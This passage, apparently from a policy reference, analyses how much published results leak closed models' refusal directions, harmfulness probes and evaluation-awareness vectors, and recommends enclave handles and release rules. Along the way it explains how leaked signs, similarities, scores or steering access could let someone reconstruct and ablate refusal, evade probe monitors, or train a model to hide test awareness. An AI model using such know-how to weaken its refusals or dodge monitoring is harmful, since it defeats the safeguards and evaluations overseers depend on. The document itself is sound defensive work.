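Even much smaller files would leak some information. The signs of 1,024 coordinates fit in 128 bytes and give a similarity of 0.28, and 128 signs fit in 16 bytes and give 0.10. Two numbers normally take up 16 bytes, so a size limit strict enough to prevent this leak would also block almost any table of results.

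Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, and in some models a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Suppose eight of the 8,192 coordinates, all the same size, account for half of the direction's squared length. The signs alone then give a similarity of only 0.59. Storing the positions and values of those eight coordinates takes about 30 more bytes and raises the similarity to 0.90, if the other coordinates keep their signs and share a suitable size. Uneven coordinates therefore protect the vector only from someone who doesn't store the large ones separately.

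A malicious user could also hide the signs in an innocent-looking file. All 8,192 signs can be encoded in about 2,500 numbers by using one surplus digit in each. Rounding every exported number to the precision the research needs removes the surplus digits, and is more useful than limiting file size.

### Similarities to known directions

A paper on refusal might report the cosine similarity between a closed model's refusal direction and other vectors. A reader who knows another vector's coordinates in the same model can use its similarity to narrow down slightly where the refusal direction lies.

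Take the refusal direction r = (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the earlier example. Its similarity is 0.6 to (1, 0, 0) and 0 to (0, 1, 0). Someone who knows only these two numbers can estimate r as 0.6 · (1, 0, 0) + 0 · (0, 1, 0) = (0.6, 0, 0). This estimate has a similarity of 0.6 to the real direction. In general, if the known directions are at right angles to each other and the published similarities are s₁ to s_k, the best estimate has a similarity to r of

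√(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²)

Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost at right angles, and the square of each one's similarity to r averages 1/4096. Fifty exact similarities to known random directions therefore allow an estimate with a similarity of about

√(50/4096) = 0.11

This similarity is seven times what a single random vector typically has, though still far from a match with the real direction. Further releases increase it, even if they appear in different papers.

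| Exact similarities released | Similarity of the estimate to the real direction |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 0.70 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 |

Rounding helps only if it is coarse. A random direction's similarity to r is typically around 0.016, so rounding to two decimal places preserves most of the information. Rounding to one decimal place turns all but about one in 700 of these similarities into zero, but it keeps what most readers want to know, such as whether two directions have a similarity of 0.1 or 0.8.

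Comparisons with related vectors can reveal much more than comparisons with random ones. If a paper reports that a closed model's direction has a similarity of 0.9 to a vector from its open parent, an attacker learns from that one number that the public vector is a good substitute. The reviewers can calculate this leakage exactly, because they have the real direction, r. They would collect every vector that outsiders know and that appears in a past or proposed comparison, compute the best estimate of r from the similarities, and check how close the estimate is to r.

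If both vectors stay inside the enclave, their similarity does not reveal the coordinates of either one. A paper could report that the refusal and harmfulness directions have a similarity of 0.7 without helping anyone locate them. A table of one direction's similarities to many named concepts is an exception, because it might serve as one of Cristofano's recipes.

### Scores, averages and handles

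Attackers who have a list of probe scores but not the activations behind them can only compare the scores. If the list contains harmful requests in many wordings, this can still show them which wordings the probe scores lowest. Attackers with an open parent of the model can also estimate each activation x, so each score r · x gives them an approximate equation for the direction r. A few thousand scores might then determine most of r. Publishing a probe's accuracy and false-alarm rate instead of individual scores avoids both problems.

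Averages can reveal individual scores if users can choose the test set. Suppose three prompts have an average score of 2.0, and adding a fourth raises the average to 2.5. The totals are 6 and 10, so the fourth prompt scored 4. Operators can prevent this by fixing the test sets in advance and refusing averages over sets that differ by only a few prompts.

Readers of an average also need evidence that it came from the stated model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol in which an enclave runs a benchmark, certifies which model, code and data it used, and publishes the result in a public registry. An operator could also publish a hash of the vector. Anyone who later works with the vector inside the enclave could then confirm that it is the one used in the published research, but nobody could recover the coordinates from the hash.

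A named handle lets approved users work with a vector that stays inside the enclave. They ask the enclave to apply, say, "refusal vector 3" at a chosen strength to new prompts. Other researchers can then repeat an experiment, vary it and compare the vector with random ones, which they couldn't do with the published numbers alone. The operator can log each use and revoke access. Someone who steals an account can get harmful answers until the operator revokes access, but can't take the vector to another service.

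This protection fails if the user can also read activations. Applying the vector changes the activation from x to x + αr, so the user can subtract one from the other to get αr in a single request. Next-token probabilities can also leak information about the vector, though more slowly. An operator can give trusted evaluators both the handle and the activations if they work in an enclave that controls what they export. Other users should get only text, generated at steering strengths the operator has tested.

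A handle is also only as secure as the enclave behind it. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, though it adds a useful layer of defence. The operator would also need ordinary safeguards, such as identity checks and access that expires.

### Arguments over publication

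The usual argument for publishing a vector, that others can repeat the work, is weaker when the model is closed. If a paper claims that ablating a direction cut refusals from 95% to 1%, someone who has only the file can't test the claim, because they have no model to ablate it from. Someone with access to the enclave can test it using the copy stored there. A public copy helps replication mainly when outsiders can edit the closed model's activations outside the enclave, which is also when it is most useful to attackers.

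A public copy of a direction still has some value. Few people will get access to an enclave, and a developer can end that access or retire the model, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. Researchers could also use public vectors to study how directions change between versions, or to trace which models descend from which. Rounded similarities computed inside the enclave would answer many of these questions, but researchers would have to compute them while the model is still available.

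Independent checking is a stronger reason for openness, because a developer could cite security to block an embarrassing finding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators keep editorial control of their reports, that developers have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and that evaluators say whether a redaction is material to their conclusions. Under these rules, a developer could keep the coordinates of a refusal direction secret but could not stop an evaluator from reporting that the direction exists and how many refusals it removes.

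Defensive research is a weaker reason to let refusal directions leave the enclave. A provider that wants to remove the refusal direction from users' vectors can compute the direction itself. Outsiders can develop such defences on open models and need the closed model's direction only for a final test, which they can run inside the enclave. A cloud company that hosts the same closed model might need the direction, but the developer can share it privately.

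However, publication is irreversible, and material shared with a selected group can become public. RUSI cites LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Future access also matters, because a new steering interface or a successor built on the same weights could let attackers use a vector that is useless to them today. The risk therefore ends only when the original model and all its descendants are out of service.

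An operator who refuses an export can approve it later, but nobody can withdraw a public file, which is a reason to wait when the added risk is uncertain and a handle can serve most of the research. It doesn't justify refusing every export. Secrecy protects little if users can already compute the vector themselves, and blind search or prompt attacks may achieve much of the same result without it. Operators should also have to give reasons for a refusal and set a date to reconsider it, so that a temporary refusal doesn't become permanent by neglect.

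### Three vectors

These arguments fairly clearly favor keeping a current closed model's refusal direction inside the enclave. There is no good evidence that the direction helps outsiders who can only send prompts, but it could help them a great deal if a steering interface opened, and a public copy would offer researchers little in the meantime. The operator can instead release refusal rates before and after ablation, rounded similarities and a hash, and give approved users a handle to the direction. It can also publish the prompts and method used to compute the direction. This adds little risk, because anyone able to follow that recipe could instead use a published recipe for open models.

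A harmfulness probe needs more checks because an attacker could use its parameters in two ways. If the probe's direction also steers the model, an attacker can apply it through a steering interface. The reviewers should therefore count refusals when the direction is added, subtracted and ablated, especially since a harmfulness direction read at the wrong token may largely coincide with the refusal direction. If the provider uses the probe as a live monitor, its parameters may also help someone evade it, mainly someone who has the open model from which the closed one was derived. In that case, the operator should withhold both the direction and the threshold. The operator should never release a direction that serves as a secret key.

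A probe that passes these checks and isn't used in a live defence is a reasonable candidate for export, but outsiders can't run it without the closed model's activations. They may learn more from the labelled prompts used to train it, which they can use to train probes on their own models.

An evaluation-awareness vector has the strongest research case for export of the three. Apollo Research warns that governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control without deeper access, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. But evaluators need to apply the vector to the model, so a handle meets most of that need.

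Less is known about the risks of such a vector. Suppressing evaluation awareness somewhat increased misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's models, so someone might use the vector to make a model behave worse. It might also weaken refusals, as several vectors with harmless labels did in open models. Before exporting it, reviewers would have to test it on the closed model as thoroughly as a provider should test a menu entry, with random vectors as a control.

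If a model answers none of n harmful test requests, the true rate at which it answers such requests could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper limit is about 3% for 100 requests and 1% for 300.

Evaluators may have a separate reason to keep this vector secret, including from the developer. Double-blind evaluations hide prompts so that no one can train a model on them. A developer who had an evaluator's vector could similarly train a model until the vector no longer detected the model's awareness of being tested, perhaps without reducing that awareness. Nobody seems to have tested how easily this would happen. An enclave that can hide an evaluator's prompts could hide the vector too.

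### A decision table

The table below is this reference's own analysis, not any developer's or evaluator's policy. "Possible later" means access that outsiders might plausibly gain while the model, or any model built on its weights, is in service. Most leading closed models belong in the second row because outsiders can only send prompts and usually can't rule out a steering interface or a successor built on the same weights. "After testing" means the vector weakened refusals no more than random vectors did.

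| Outsiders' access now | Possible later | Refusal direction | Harmfulness probe | Evaluation-awareness vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Prompts only, with successors trained from scratch | Share with named researchers; publish once the model is retired | Export after testing, unless a live monitor uses it | Export after testing, unless evaluators need it secret |
| Prompts | Uploading vectors, or a successor built on the same weights | Keep inside; release results, a hash and a handle | Keep inside; release accuracy and false-alarm rates | Keep inside; give evaluators a handle |
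| Prompts | Downloading the weights | Wait for the weights, then publish | Wait for the weights, then publish unless a hosted service relies on it | Give evaluators a handle until then |
| Uploading vectors, with text returned | The same | Keep inside, and block it at the interface | Keep inside; block it too if it weakens refusals | Give evaluators a handle; export only after testing |
| Uploading vectors and reading activations | The same | Restrict the interface first, because users can compute the direction themselves | Export after testing, unless a live monitor uses it | Export after testing, unless evaluators need it secret |
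| Downloading the weights | The same | Publish | Publish, unless a hosted service relies on it | Publish, unless evaluators need it secret |
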